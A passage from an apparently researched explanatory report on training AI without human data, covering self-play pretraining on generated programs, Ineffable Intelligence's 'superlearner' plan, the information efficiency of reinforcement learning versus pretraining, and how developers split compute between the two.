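A loss of 5.34 bits corresponds to a typical probability of 2.5 per cent for the true byte, compared with 0.4 per cent for a blind guess. The shuffled rewards gave the generator no information about which programs were useful, yet the learner kept about three-quarters of its advantage over random programs on text and melodies, though only about a third on images. Other parts of the procedure, perhaps the altered and repeated programs, must therefore account for much of the gain on text and melodies.

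### What the learner could predict

The main test used several sizes of model, each trained on up to 34 billion bytes of generated data. The researchers then measured how well the learners predicted natural data, without any further training. The loss followed a power law in computation C:

L(C) = E + A / C^α

For web text, α was 0.123, so ten times the computation removed about 25 per cent of the loss above the floor E. For melodies, α was 0.249 and the reduction was 44 per cent. Images and speech followed the same kind of curve. Published exponents for models that train directly on text range from 0.048 to 0.099. These exponents measure only how quickly the loss approaches its floor, which should be higher for a model that has never seen text.

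Some of these gains reflect very simple learning. The DNA test uses only eight of the 256 possible byte values, and learning this alone cuts the loss from 8 bits to 3. In the small-scale comparison, a learner trained on random programs only reached about this level (3.02 bits), while self-play reached 2.29.

Training on programs drawn from a fixed distribution that favors short ones gave much slower progress than self-play, although both used programs in the same language. The researchers also compared self-play with training on random grammars, which are sets of rules for building strings out of nested parts. The grammars did better on text and code, and self-play did better on images, music and speech. If developers know what kind of data a model will process, a hand-designed source of training data can still be the better choice.

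By round 512, the generator had also written programs that print Fibonacci numbers, in which each number is the sum of the two before it, and geometric, quadratic and cubic sequences. All numbers wrap round to 0 after 255. The researchers found none of these sequences in 164 million randomly chosen programs, which implies that random search would take more than 53,000 rounds on average to find one. They have not yet tested whether such sequences are what helps the learner with natural data.

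The learner could pick up new tasks from examples in its input, with its weights fixed. After enough examples, it almost always reversed strings and looked up entries in a list correctly. When the examples showed pairs of numbers with their sums, it first copied earlier numbers. After about four examples it got the lower half of the sum's binary digits right, and by eight it had begun to get the upper half right too.

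### How far the result goes

All the models had fewer than 25 million parameters, less than 1/26,000 the size of DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Nobody knows whether the power laws continue at larger sizes, and the researchers expect scaling up may require a more expressive programming language.

People and natural data also had some influence. The researchers chose settings such as the learning rate by checking the loss on web text and DNA, although they never trained the networks on either. They also added ten shortcuts to the language, based partly on patterns common in programs written by people. The fixed distribution had the same shortcuts, so the shortcuts don't explain why self-play beat it.

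Self-play was useful preparation for ordinary training. A 24.4-million-parameter model that began with self-play finished learning from a set of sound recordings after 320 million tokens, while one that began with random weights took 496 million. The final difference in loss was small, however, and the token counts exclude the computation spent on self-play.

A model with a lower loss on text may not have much better language skills. In *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning*, Veitsman, Mayer Martins and colleagues (2026) first trained small models on artificial grammars, piano music or other non-language data, and then on English, Dutch and Chinese. Several of these sources lowered the loss, but none reliably improved scores on language tests. Extra English text lowered the loss far more than any of them.

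### What computation can supply

Running simple programs can teach a network something, even though computation cannot add information in the classical sense. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that AlphaZero poses the same puzzle, since its large network grew out of a few rules and a short training algorithm. Training helps a player with limited computing power because it can find useful patterns in advance and store them. With unlimited computing power, the player would gain nothing from training, because it could work out every consequence of the rules when needed.

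Cowsik and colleagues use this idea to divide what a predictor learns into two parts. Universal structure consists of patterns that many different processes share, such as repetition, counting and nesting. Contingent information consists of facts about a particular world or dataset that could have been otherwise. The scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues has a single term for data, which the new formula splits in two:

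L = E + A / N^α + B / D_c^β + C / D_u^γ

N is the number of parameters, D_c the effective amount of contingent information and D_u the effective amount of universal structure. E is the unpredictable remainder, and the other letters are constants. Human text increases both D_c and D_u, but self-play increases only D_u, so the contingent term does not change.

Suppose that E is 1 bit for some dataset, the contingent and universal terms are 2 bits each, and the model is large enough that its size doesn't matter. The loss is then 5 bits. If γ is 0.3, ten times as much universal structure halves the universal term and lowers the loss to 4 bits. A thousand times as much lowers it to 3.25, but no amount can lower it below 3.

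The formula explains why the loss could fall as a power law without natural data, but the researchers did not measure D_c and D_u separately, so it remains an interpretation. Three examples show how the division works:

- **There is no largest prime number.** This follows from what numbers are, so a system could in principle discover it by computation alone.
- **Canberra is the capital of Australia.** A universal machine can print this sentence, but it can just as easily print that the capital is Sydney. If anything, a preference for short programs favors Sydney, which has fewer letters.
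- **A certain drug's concentration in the blood halves every six hours.** Repeated halving is universal, and computation is enough to show that a sixteenth of the drug remains after a day. The six hours are contingent, and somebody has to measure them.

Go requires almost no contingent information beyond its rules, which helps explain why AlphaGo Zero could learn without human games. The conventions that people follow in Diplomacy are contingent, and self-play did not find them.

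In practice, computation may also miss some universal structure. In *Learning to Learn a Language*, Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026) trained a 300-million-parameter model on artificial sequences from a hand-designed source. Given a million binary digits of π, the model predicted the next digit no better than chance. A short program can calculate those digits, but that program can't be identified from the digits alone.

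### Where the facts would have to come from

A system trained without human data needs another source of contingent facts about the world. According to Xinhua's *Study finds AI can learn without real-world data* (2026), the researchers stress that their method cannot teach an AI facts about the real world without exposure to it. They suggest that the method could help future systems learn more efficiently from real data.

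Human data can also reach a model through its input. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich gave their model up to a million bytes of Wikipedia as input, without changing its weights. Its loss fell from 8 bits per byte to between 0.9 and 2.4, depending on the language, which is still worse than ordinary language models achieve. Everything the model learned about those languages came from the human text in its input.

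Good average performance on artificial programs also doesn't guarantee good performance in a particular real setting. In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) prove that a learner whose average error exceeds the ideal predictor's by a small amount η can have an excess error as large as roughly η/w in one environment, where w is that environment's share of the training distribution. If η is 0.01 and w is one in a million, η/w is 10,000. Programs resembling a hospital or a national economy would be very rare in the training distribution, so a learner would need data from the hospital or economy itself.

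Instruments can supply many such facts without human records. A telescope can show where a planet is, and a sequencing machine can read a genome. Learning about people's languages, laws and wishes without those records requires interacting with people. The company Ineffable Intelligence proposes a "superlearner" that would learn everything from experience, so it would have to gather both kinds of fact itself. This could be slow even for a very capable system. Measuring how long a drug stays in the blood, for example, means giving it to patients and waiting, while human records already contain the answer for thousands of drugs.

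## The plan for a system that learns everything from experience: Ineffable Intelligence

Ineffable Intelligence is a London company that aims to build a superintelligence without training it on human data at any stage. Its founder, David Silver, led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo. Much of the thinking behind the company comes from Richard Sutton, who taught Silver and won the 2024 Turing Award. Silver and Sutton agree that machines should learn from experience, but they run separate ventures and disagree about whether a simulator can provide that experience.

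### The bitter lesson

Sutton (2019) concluded in *The Bitter Lesson* that, over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit computation had beaten methods built on human knowledge by a large margin. The cause was the falling price of computation. During a single research project, computing power is roughly fixed, so researchers improve a program mainly by adding what they know. Over a somewhat longer period, computing power grows enormously, and methods that can use the increase overtake the others.

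In 1997, for example, a chess program based on massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, while most researchers in the field were trying to capture human understanding of the game. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook programs built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. To Sutton, two methods seemed to scale without limit, search and learning. He advised researchers to build in only the means of making discoveries, not what people had already discovered.

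Both sides of the dispute over human data can appeal to this essay. Pretraining is also a general method that uses vast amounts of computation, and one of Sutton's success stories, modern speech recognition, learns from huge training sets of people talking. Sutton criticizes knowledge that researchers write into a program by hand. His criticism extends to human data only if the supply of such data can't keep growing along with computing power.

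The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2019) replied within days, in *A Better Lesson*, that successful systems still depended on human ingenuity, for instance in designing networks that recognise an object wherever it appears in a picture.

### The case against human data

Silver and Sutton argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that developers have used, or will soon use, most of the high-quality data that could improve a strong system, and that progress from imitation alone is slowing. Synthetic data from a fixed procedure would not help for long, because a learner soon outgrows it. The data have to improve along with the learner, as they do in self-play. Silver has compared human data to a fossil fuel, according to FutureSearch's *How Long Will David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence Stay Dark?*. Both took a long time to build up, and developers are using human data much faster than people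 can add to it.

Silver and Sutton's claim that progress was slowing looked more plausible when they made it in April 2025 than it does now, because the loss of OpenAI's base models fell steeply the following year. The training data is undisclosed, however, so the fall doesn't show that human text is still plentiful.

Silver and Sutton also argue that imitation passes on mistakes. An agent that had learned to reason from people 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one that had learned from people 1,000 years ago, in terms of God. Better imitation would not have led either agent to modern physics, which people reached by forming hypotheses, running experiments and revising their ideas. Silver and Sutton think an agent that can't do this will become an echo chamber for existing knowledge. But the physicists who overturned old theories had nearly always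 studied them first, so the example supports adding experiments to human knowledge at least as well as it supports starting without it.

The investor Index Ventures puts the argument more strongly in *The Superlearner*, which describes Ineffable's thesis as the claim that human knowledge is the ceiling on intelligence. If this means that no system trained on human data can exceed human knowledge, the proofs of autumn 2026 refute it, though not the narrower claim that imitation needs some other source of learning to go further.

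Silver has another reason for leaving out human data, which doesn't depend on such data imposing a ceiling. In a talk in Heidelberg reported by Physics World, he said that giving a machine what people already know doesn't answer AI's deepest question, how a machine can learn to solve problems for itself. Someone who mainly wants to answer that question has a reason to exclude human data even if using it would be quicker.

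### Streams, actions, rewards and reasoning

The agents that Silver and Sutton describe would differ from a chatbot in four ways. First, they would learn from a continuous stream of experience. A chatbot typically carries little or nothing from one conversation to the next, and it aims only to answer the current question well. These agents could track someone's sleep and exercise for months, learn from how their advice turned out, and accept worse results in the short term for better ones in the long term.

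Second, they would act in the world and observe it directly, instead of communicating only through text. They might run code, operate a telescope or control a robotic arm in a laboratory.

Third, their rewards would come from measured consequences, such as exam results, the strength of a material or the level of carbon dioxide in the air. A single measurement makes a poor goal for a general assistant, so Silver and Sutton suggest a second neural network that combines many measurements into a reward and adjusts the combination to suit the user. Suppose a user asks to get fitter, and the reward is

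reward = w₁ × extra hours of sleep + w₂ × extra thousands of steps

Both weights start at 1. A late-night walk that adds 3,000 steps but cuts sleep by an hour earns 3 − 1 = 2, while a lunchtime walk that adds 1,000 steps and doesn't affect sleep earns 1, so the agent learns to recommend the late walk. The user then complains of being tired, and the network raises w₁ to 3. The late walk now earns 0 and the lunchtime walk still earns 1, so the agent learns to recommend the lunchtime walk instead. The agent learns from measurements every day, and the person only has to give feedback occasionally. Silver and Sutton argue that this way, a small amount of human data could guide a large amount of independent learning.

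This sketch leaves out the hard part. The blog essay *Experience Is More Than Reward* objects that the paper doesn't explain which observations should become rewards, or which should take priority when two conflict. In the fitness example, someone chose to measure sleep and steps. If the late walks had been bad for the user's knees, neither measurement would have shown it.

Fourth, the agents could reason in ways that people don't. A language model can, in principle, carry out any computation by writing intermediate steps, but Silver and Sutton doubt that human language is the best medium for reasoning. A system that learned how to think from experience might find a more efficient medium. It could also learn a world model, which predicts the results of each possible action, and use it to plan, much as MuZero did in board games.

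The paper allows much more use of human data than Ineffable's plan does. It says that agents will learn "predominantly" from experience, and its main example of the new era, AlphaProof, started with human proofs. A language model that learns to program by running its code and observing the results already fits part of the paper's description.

### The company and its superlearner

The entrepreneur Geordie Rose incorporated Ineffable in November 2025, and Silver became a director in January 2026 after leaving DeepMind, according to Kahn's *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders,’ hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* (2026). In April the company raised $1.1 billion in Europe's largest seed round ever. SiliconANGLE's *Ineffable Intelligence raises $1.1B at $5.1B valuation to build an AI ‘superlearner’* (2026) lists Nvidia, Google and the British government's Sovereign AI Fund among the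 investors.

The company calls its planned system a superlearner. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin, writing for Sequoia Capital, which co-led the funding round, say the system would discover all knowledge through its own experience, from basic movement to major intellectual breakthroughs. Without pretraining or anyone to imitate, it would learn in "a world built to teach it" and would have to rediscover language and science for itself. The company has advertised for engineers to build these worlds (Fast AI Jobs, *Member of Technical Staff, Simulated Universes*).

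By September, six people had joined Silver as cofounders. Three of them, Chris Apps, Wojciech Czarnecki and Junhyuk Oh, had worked with him on AlphaStar, so the team has experience with a game in which self-play needed records of human play. Oh, who runs reinforcement learning at Ineffable, was one of the first researchers to use AI to discover new RL algorithms. Kahn takes his hiring as a sign that the company will automate some of its research. That would extend the bitter lesson to the learning method itself, since computation would find the algorithm as well as the skills.

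Training from scratch needs a great deal of computing power. Adshead (2026) reported in June, in *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*, that Ineffable had chosen Google Cloud to supply Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. The company is also working with Nvidia on infrastructure for reinforcement learning.

According to the forecasting company FutureSearch (2026), Ineffable Intelligence had released no paper, benchmark result or demonstration as of 26 November 2026. Its website had only an introductory note from Silver and a post about the work with Nvidia.

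On a podcast in October 2026, Silver predicted "extremely strong evidence that we're on the right track within a year". At the Slush technology conference in November, he said the measure of progress would be recognisable discoveries in technology or science. A discovery that outsiders can check would be better evidence than a high score on a test the company designed itself. However, FutureSearch gives a 51 per cent probability that the first headline result will come from games or simulated environments, compared with 15 per cent for mathematics. Another superhuman game player would add little to what AlphaZero showed in 2017. A new theorem would be stronger evidence, even if language models could also prove it, because no system that started from scratch has done anything similar.

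### Sutton's objection to simulators

Sutton wants machines to keep learning from the real world for as long as they operate. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he objects to the phrase "continual learning", arguing that all learning is continual and only recent AI practice makes the idea sound special. His venture, Oak Lab, regards synthetic data as a mistake because the world is larger than any simulator. A simulator has to fit inside a computer, so it leaves out almost everything, and its designers have to guess in advance which details will matter.

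Sutton calls his proposed design OaK, short for Options and Knowledge, according to *The Era of Experience* (2025), a set of notes on one of his talks. An option is a way of behaving plus a rule for when to stop, such as walking until you reach the station. The knowledge consists of predictions about where each option will lead. An agent with both can plan a trip across a city in a few large steps, without considering every movement of its legs.

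On this question, Sutton's view is closer than Silver's to the paper they wrote together. The paper placed the "era of simulation" in the past and said that agents from that era never bridged the gap between simulators, with their closed problems and precise rewards, and the open-ended real world. Ineffable is returning to simulation in the hope that much richer simulators will close the gap.

Simulation is attractive mainly because it is fast, though Silver also considers it safer. OpenAI Five played 45,000 years of Dota in ten months, about 54,000 times faster than real time. A fleet of 10,000 robots working day and night would need four and a half years to gather that much experience, and Dota is only one game. Sutton's approach therefore depends on algorithms that learn far more from each hour of experience than OpenAI Five did, while Silver's depends on simulators that contain enough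 of what matters, and neither the algorithms nor the simulators exist yet.

### What evolution built in

Sutton gave his view of language models on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2025, calling reinforcement learning "basic AI" and saying that the problem of intelligence is to understand your world. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, replied that animals are a misleading model for learning from scratch. A newborn zebra can run within about an hour, which it could not have learned by twitching its muscles at random and waiting for a reward. Evolution built most of that ability into its brain. Developers can't rerun evolution, so in Karpathy's view they use pretraining as a crude but practical substitute.

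One of Ineffable's investors has an answer to this. In *On a Mission to Make First Contact with Superintelligence*, Sriramagiri, Persson and colleagues point out that evolution had no existing intelligence to imitate, only creatures that acted in the world and survived or died. This shows that intelligence can arise without human data. It is much weaker evidence that a company can afford the process, since evolution took nearly four billion years and an immense number of creatures.

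The size of the genome gives Silver a better reply. Human DNA has about 3.1 billion letters, each carrying at most two bits, which comes to less than 800 megabytes. The weights of DeepSeek-R1-Zero take up more than 800 times as much space at one byte each. Whatever evolution gives a newborn must therefore be quite compact, and is probably more a good learning method and some useful instincts than detailed knowledge. Pretraining instead supplies a huge stock of facts and habits. If a compact learning method is what matters, researchers might be able to find one, perhaps with the automated search that Oh has worked on. But even a compact method could be very hard to find.

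### The cost of rediscovery

People learn much of what they know from others rather than from their own experience. A child picks up language from adults and science from teachers and books, and each generation starts from what the last one knew. A superlearner with nobody to imitate would have to work out for itself everything a civilisation has learned, some of which took thousands of years.

AlphaGo Zero is the obvious counterexample, since it found in days much of what Go players had worked out over many centuries. A system that did the same in physics or medicine would justify Silver's confidence. But everything AlphaGo Zero discovered followed from the rules of Go, whereas physics and medicine also depend on facts that computation alone can't supply.

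Another difficulty is that the system would have to learn a human language before it could explain a discovery or understand a request. Simulated agents could well invent a language if talking helped them earn rewards, but it wouldn't be English, for the same reason that DORA's conventions in Diplomacy weren't human ones.

Ineffable would also have to show that it gains something by starting from nothing. Fortune (2026) describes Silver as one of RL's most dogmatic proponents, who argued that it was the only way to create an AI that could surpass human knowledge. Language models trained with RL have since surpassed human knowledge in parts of mathematics. The remaining argument for starting from nothing is that human data might steer a system away from ideas that people would never think of. The Go control experiment supports this only weakly, because its human-trained network never went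 on to learn from reward. Settling the matter outside games would require comparing a system that starts with human data and then learns from a great deal of experience with one that has only the experience, and no one has done this.

### Who builds the world

A simulator contains the knowledge of the people who built it. If engineers build a world in which objects obey Newton's laws, an agent there could rediscover the laws they programmed by throwing things and watching them fall. It could never discover relativity, because nothing in its world behaves relativistically. An abstract world with arbitrary rules would contain less human knowledge, but what the agent learns there may be less relevant to the real world.

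However, a learner can use rules in ways their author never thought of. People invented Go, and AlphaGo Zero still found moves that no person had considered. In the Newtonian world, an agent might invent a machine that no engineer had thought of, and it would work in reality as long as the simulator was accurate enough. Simulation is therefore more likely to produce new technology, which uses known laws, than new fundamental science, which has to find unknown ones, though either would meet Silver's test of success.

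Designers also draw on human knowledge when they choose the reward. Silver and Sutton mention the hypothesis that one simple reward could be enough to produce broad intelligence, because even a simple goal in a complex world demands many skills. A creature rewarded only for staying alive might need to see, move, remember and cooperate. But every species on Earth has had to survive, and only one has developed science. If the designers want a scientist, they will probably have to build worlds in which doing science is rewarded, which requires some idea of what good science looks like. OpenAI's engineers had to make a similar choice when they rewarded their Dota program for collecting gold.

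Ineffable could answer that the simulator doesn't need to contain the facts of our world, because its purpose is to produce a good learner. According to FutureSearch, some of the company's early staff worked on XLand, a DeepMind project in which agents trained on a vast number of automatically generated games and learned to cope with new ones. A superlearner that had mastered enough different worlds might pick up the facts of ours quickly. The simulator would then have the role that Karpathy gives to evolution, and the superlearner would learn the rest from the real world.

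Such a system would have good reason to read. *Experience Is More Than Reward* notes that language can be fixed training data, but can also give an agent new observations, instructions and disagreements while it is learning. An agent that looked up a drug's half-life and checked the figure against a patient's blood tests would be learning from experience in Silver and Sutton's sense, even though people had supplied the figure.

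## What the cases share and where they differ: reward, cost and reach

Of the eight cases, only Ineffable's superlearner has no results to show, so its row in this table describes a plan.

| Case | What came from people | What came from experience | What judged success | Where the ability applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | The rules of Go | Every game it learned from | The rules | Go |
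| AlphaStar, Diplodocus and Cicero | Records of games and, for Cicero, messages | Self-play with a penalty for departing from human play | The rules, plus closeness to human play | One game each |
| OpenAI's base models | Text and code, in an undisclosed mix | Unknown | The next token in the text | Almost anything people write about |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 14.8 trillion tokens of text, and questions with known answers | 5.3 million attempts | An answer checker and software tests | Mathematics, science and code |
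| AlphaProof | Text, code, Lean proofs and about a million problems | About 100 million proofs | Lean | Formal mathematics |
| Absolute Zero | The base model's text and code | Its own tasks and answers | A Python interpreter | Code and mathematics |
| Self-play pretraining | A minimal programming language | Programs and their output | The next byte of output, and a measure of learning progress | Weak prediction of text, images and sound |
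| Ineffable's superlearner | The simulated worlds and their rewards | Everything else | Rewards in those worlds | All knowledge, if the plan works |

In most rows, the system gained breadth from human text, and training on reward then improved it at tasks whose results could be checked. AlphaGo Zero had an exact reward signal and went far beyond human players, but it could only play Go. AlphaZero's method worked for three games, but each game needed its own training run. Base models, by contrast, cover almost every subject, but their training favors the most likely continuation over the best one.

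Diplomacy doesn't fit this pattern neatly. Every game can be scored exactly from the rules, but if a program practises only with copies of itself, its scores show how well it plays with those copies rather than with people. Exact scoring is enough only if practice resembles the conditions in which people will use the system.

Self-play pretraining is another exception, because it produced some breadth without human text, though no knowledge of any subject.

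The mathematical proofs of autumn 2026 are the most important test. General models went beyond what human mathematicians had achieved, and did so without becoming specialists, so a broadly trained model can achieve superhuman results. But too little has been disclosed about the models' training to tell whether a verifier was necessary.

### How much an attempt can teach

The two sources of training signal also differ greatly in cost. One way to compare them is to count bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If a model succeeds with probability *p*, a pass/fail reward carries on average

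H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

At a success rate of 1 per cent, a success is a surprise worth 6.6 bits, but it happens once in a hundred attempts. A failure is worth only 0.014 bits, because it was almost certain. The average is 0.01 × 6.6 + 0.99 × 0.014, or about 0.08 bits. At 50 per cent, either result is worth exactly one bit, which is the maximum. If each attempt takes 10,000 tokens, the cost of a bit is as follows:

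| Success rate | Bits per attempt | Tokens written per bit |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 0.00002 | 470 million |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 880,000 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 124,000 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 21,000 |
| 50% | 1 | 10,000 |
| 90% | 0.47 | 21,000 |

Pretraining gets a signal from every token. The loss of about 0.76 nats that OpenAI measured on code equals 1.1 bits per token, so 10,000 tokens would carry up to 11,000 bits. Some of that is noise that no model could predict, but the signal is still much larger than in reinforcement learning.

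Self-play suits two-player games partly because an equally strong opponent keeps the win rate near 50 per cent, where, as the table shows, each result is most informative. AlphaGo Zero received far more than one bit per game because its search also supplied a target for every move.

A policy with random weights has difficulty succeeding even once. In the earlier example of a single acceptable answer, 20 tokens long, an untrained predictor that is given the answer gets log₂ 50,000, or 15.6 bits, from each token, or 312 bits in all. An untrained policy would get the same 312 bits from its first success, but it succeeds only once in about 10⁹⁴ attempts. Open-ended tasks accept many answers, but this helps little. Even with a trillion trillion acceptable answers of that length, the chance of success on each attempt would be only one in 10⁷⁰.

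Pretraining removes the obstacle by making each suitable token likely. If the model gives every correct token a probability of 0.8, it produces the whole answer about once in 87 attempts. A group of 16 attempts, as in DeepSeek's training, has a 17 per cent chance of including a success to reinforce. For this reason, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* that learning from experience alone is not yet practical for reasoning in language models.

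A system that starts from scratch therefore needs tasks it can sometimes complete by acting at random, followed by a long series of slightly harder ones. Self-play provides both in Go, but Ineffable would have to build them into its simulated worlds.

### Ord's argument

Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford AIGI, 2025) extends the comparison of bits into a broader argument. Ord estimates that a token offers a model at most 16 bits at the start of pretraining and about 3 by the end. As a check, he notes that GPT-4 trained on roughly 10 trillion tokens and had roughly a trillion weights, which could hold about 30 trillion bits, or 3 bits of storage per token.

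For RL, Ord used DeepSeek's models as a guide. R1 generated about 12,000 tokens for each AIME problem, and an update in May 2025 generated about 23,000, so a pass/fail reward gave less than one bit per 10,000 tokens. An agent working on a task that takes a person an hour or two might generate a million tokens before it receives a reward. Ord concludes that, for such tasks, RL provides around a millionth as much information per unit of computation as pretraining.

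Ord expects the shortage to limit the range of a model's abilities more than its skill at any one task. DeepMind's early agents became superhuman at individual Atari games, but training on one game usually made it harder for them to learn another. Pretraining covers thousands of subjects that developers never had in mind, and GPT-3 and GPT-4 had abilities that surprised even their developers. Ord predicts fewer such surprises as developers rely more on RL.

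In the companion paper *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord considers results instead of bits. He estimates from OpenAI's benchmark data that a model needs 10,000 times as much RL training to match the gain from using 100 times as much computation when answering. Such increases in training were practical at first because developers started from very little RL, but Ord expects further increases to become impractical soon.

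Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that there is little data on RL scaling and that RL has probably become much more efficient since OpenAI's early reasoning models. It agrees that when a model can already solve a task by reasoning for longer, doing so is often cheaper than more RL. But RL can let a model do tasks that it previously could not do with any amount of reasoning.

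### What a bit is worth

Ord acknowledges that the bit counts are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that some bits are more useful than others. The exact wording of a hasty online comment has little value to a user, while success at the task nearly always matters.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) argues that RL works because the reward, though it carries very little information, carries only information about the task. Most of the bits in pretraining, by contrast, concern things that hardly affect success, such as which of two synonyms a writer chose, and these drown out the useful ones. This is the essay's explanation for why RL often improves a language model noticeably in ten training steps, while ten steps of pretraining achieve almost nothing. The essay also points out that training a model to imitate its own successful attempts gives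 it a signal at every token, so imitation should easily beat RL if the number of bits mattered most, yet it usually works less well.

R1-Zero's rewards for correctness on 5.3 million answers carried at most 5.3 million bits, or about 660 kilobytes, yet its AIME score rose fivefold during this training. Its pretraining text offered about 5.5 terabytes of information by Ord's figure of 3 bits per token, more than eight million times as much.

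This reply works only for a model already close to what the task requires. The essay accepts that RL provides too few bits to teach something as large as a language from scratch. Ord's argument is therefore a more serious problem for Ineffable than for developers who apply RL to a strong base model. But his argument applies only to learning from reward. An agent that also learns to predict its next observation gets a signal at every moment without human data, as the learner in self-play pretraining did.

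### Denser rewards

Developers have also found ways to get more than one bit of information from an attempt. The simplest is partial credit, such as the share of software tests a program passes. A reward recorded as a 32-bit number could in theory carry 32 bits, though Ord doubts a model could use more than a few of them.

*RLP* (2025) describes a reward that works on ordinary text. Before predicting a token, the model writes some reasoning, and its reward is

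r = ln p(true token, with the reasoning) − ln p(true token, without it)

The reward compares the probability the model gives the true token after reasoning with the probability from a version of the model that doesn't reason first. If reasoning raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.5, the reward is the natural log of their ratio, ln 2.5, or about 0.92. Every token in a document can supply such a reward without a verifier, but the method depends on human text for the true tokens.

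Cursor, which makes a coding tool, adds feedback at the point where a mistake occurred. Its *Introducing Composer 2.5* gives the example of an agent that tries to call a tool that doesn't exist. One bad call among hundreds barely changes the final reward, so Cursor inserts a reminder of the available tools just before the mistake and sees how the model's token probabilities change. It then trains the model to give the new probabilities without the reminder.

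Better grading adds to the cost of each attempt. The developers of the model MiMo-V2.6-Pro used a grader that distinguishes good solutions from flawed ones in more detail than pass/fail tests can. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports that the grader accounted for 12.7 per cent of the cost of RL, generating attempts for 43.8 per cent, and updating the model for 43.5 per cent.

### How developers divide their computing power

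Few developers publish how they divide computation between pretraining and RL, and the available figures vary widely. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* reports that the company scaled up RL twentyfold on the same pretrained model, and that post-training used more computation than the base model's pretraining. Creeta's *Composer 2.5 hits near-frontier at 60 lower spend* reports that Cursor's launch graphic for Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, attributed about 85 per cent of total computation to the company's additional training and RL. That figure doesn't separate RL from further pretraining.

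At the other extreme, *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an openly documented model, states that pretraining took most of the chip time and all later training took about nine days. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, estimate that in January the Chinese developer Qwen was using about 5 per cent as much computation for post-training as for pretraining. They put the figure for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at under 5 per cent at launch, though they think Google used more for Gemini 3. The Qwen and Google figures are analysts' estimates, not company disclosures.

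Cursor's split is unusual partly because Composer 2.5 starts from Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot AI had already pretrained and released. Cursor could therefore concentrate its own spending on later training. It still gave Composer 2 additional pretraining on code before RL, and Rush explains in *A technical report on Composer 2* that a lower pretraining loss led to better results from RL. Cursor is now training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total computation.

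More RL still helps models that have already had a lot of it. *Introducing SWE-2* (Cognition, 2026) describes a coding model built on Kimi K3, which Moonshot had already trained extensively with RL. Cognition's further RL raised its score from 44.2 to 50.0 per cent on FrontierCode 1.1 and from 21.5 to 27.3 per cent on the harder Terminal-Bench 4. GPT-6 Astra scored 57.9 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4, so a large gap remained after the extra RL.

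These shares also describe only part of a developer's spending. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that the final runs behind released models took 9.6 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing budget in 2024. The figures for two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, were 12.3 and 22.6 per cent over slightly later periods. Most of the rest went on experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. Denain and Wu also assume that RL uses chips less efficiently than pretraining because it spends so much time generating text. If RL is half as efficient, it would take two-thirds of the chip time in a training run that divides its arithmetic equally between the two.

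Shen and colleagues tested how best to divide a fixed amount of computation between pretraining and RL, using chess as a small model of the training process. They pretrained networks on human games, taught them to write out possible continuations, and then used RL on puzzles with known solutions. When computation was limited, it was best to use nearly all of it for pretraining, because RL achieved little when it started from a weak network. As the amount of computation grew, the best share of RL for solving puzzles on the first attempt rose from 5 to 32 per cent for a network with 20 million parameters. When the larger networks had 16 attempts, more pretraining often helped more than RL.

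RL's share of compute may not keep rising. In *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), a theoretical study, the best split always gives pretraining the largest share of compute, and RL's share rises and then falls. The chess experiments may have covered only the rising part. Neither result is a reliable guide to the right split for a frontier model, but both suggest that pretraining and RL make each other more valuable.

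### Does the skill carry over to work without a verifier?

If skill gained in mathematics and code spread to everything else, developers could train on problems with verifiers and need little other training. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, tested whether this happens with a 4-billion-parameter base model. They trained copies on 5,000 prompts each, changing only the type of prompt and the source of the reward. They trained one copy on mathematics with a verifier and another on conversation with a reward model trained on human preferences. They also tested General-Reasoner-4B, which other researchers had trained on 230,000 questions from many fields, using a program to compare its answers with known ones.

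| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Code (HumanEval) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) | Conversation (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model only | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics with a verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| General-Reasoner-4B | 77.0 | 85.4 | 30.3 | 65.0 |
| Conversation with a reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on mathematics carried over almost completely to code. It also improved conversation a great deal, but the model's AlpacaEval 2 score was still only about half that of the model trained on conversation. Using 46 times as many questions with known answers made almost no difference to that score. Training on conversation improved mathematics nearly as much as training on mathematics did.

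Another language model judged the conversation tests, and such judges can favor long or neatly formatted answers. The gap remained, at 77.0 against 62.8, in a version of Arena-Hard that discounts length and formatting. A more basic limitation is that the base model had never learned to hold a conversation, so some of its improvement after mathematics training may come from learning to answer questions at all.

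Results from larger models are more mixed. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, used RL to train two models, with 14 and 12 billion parameters, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better while the other got worse. RL can therefore make a model worse at tasks outside its training, although an earlier study, *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), found that it consistently transferred better than training on worked examples.

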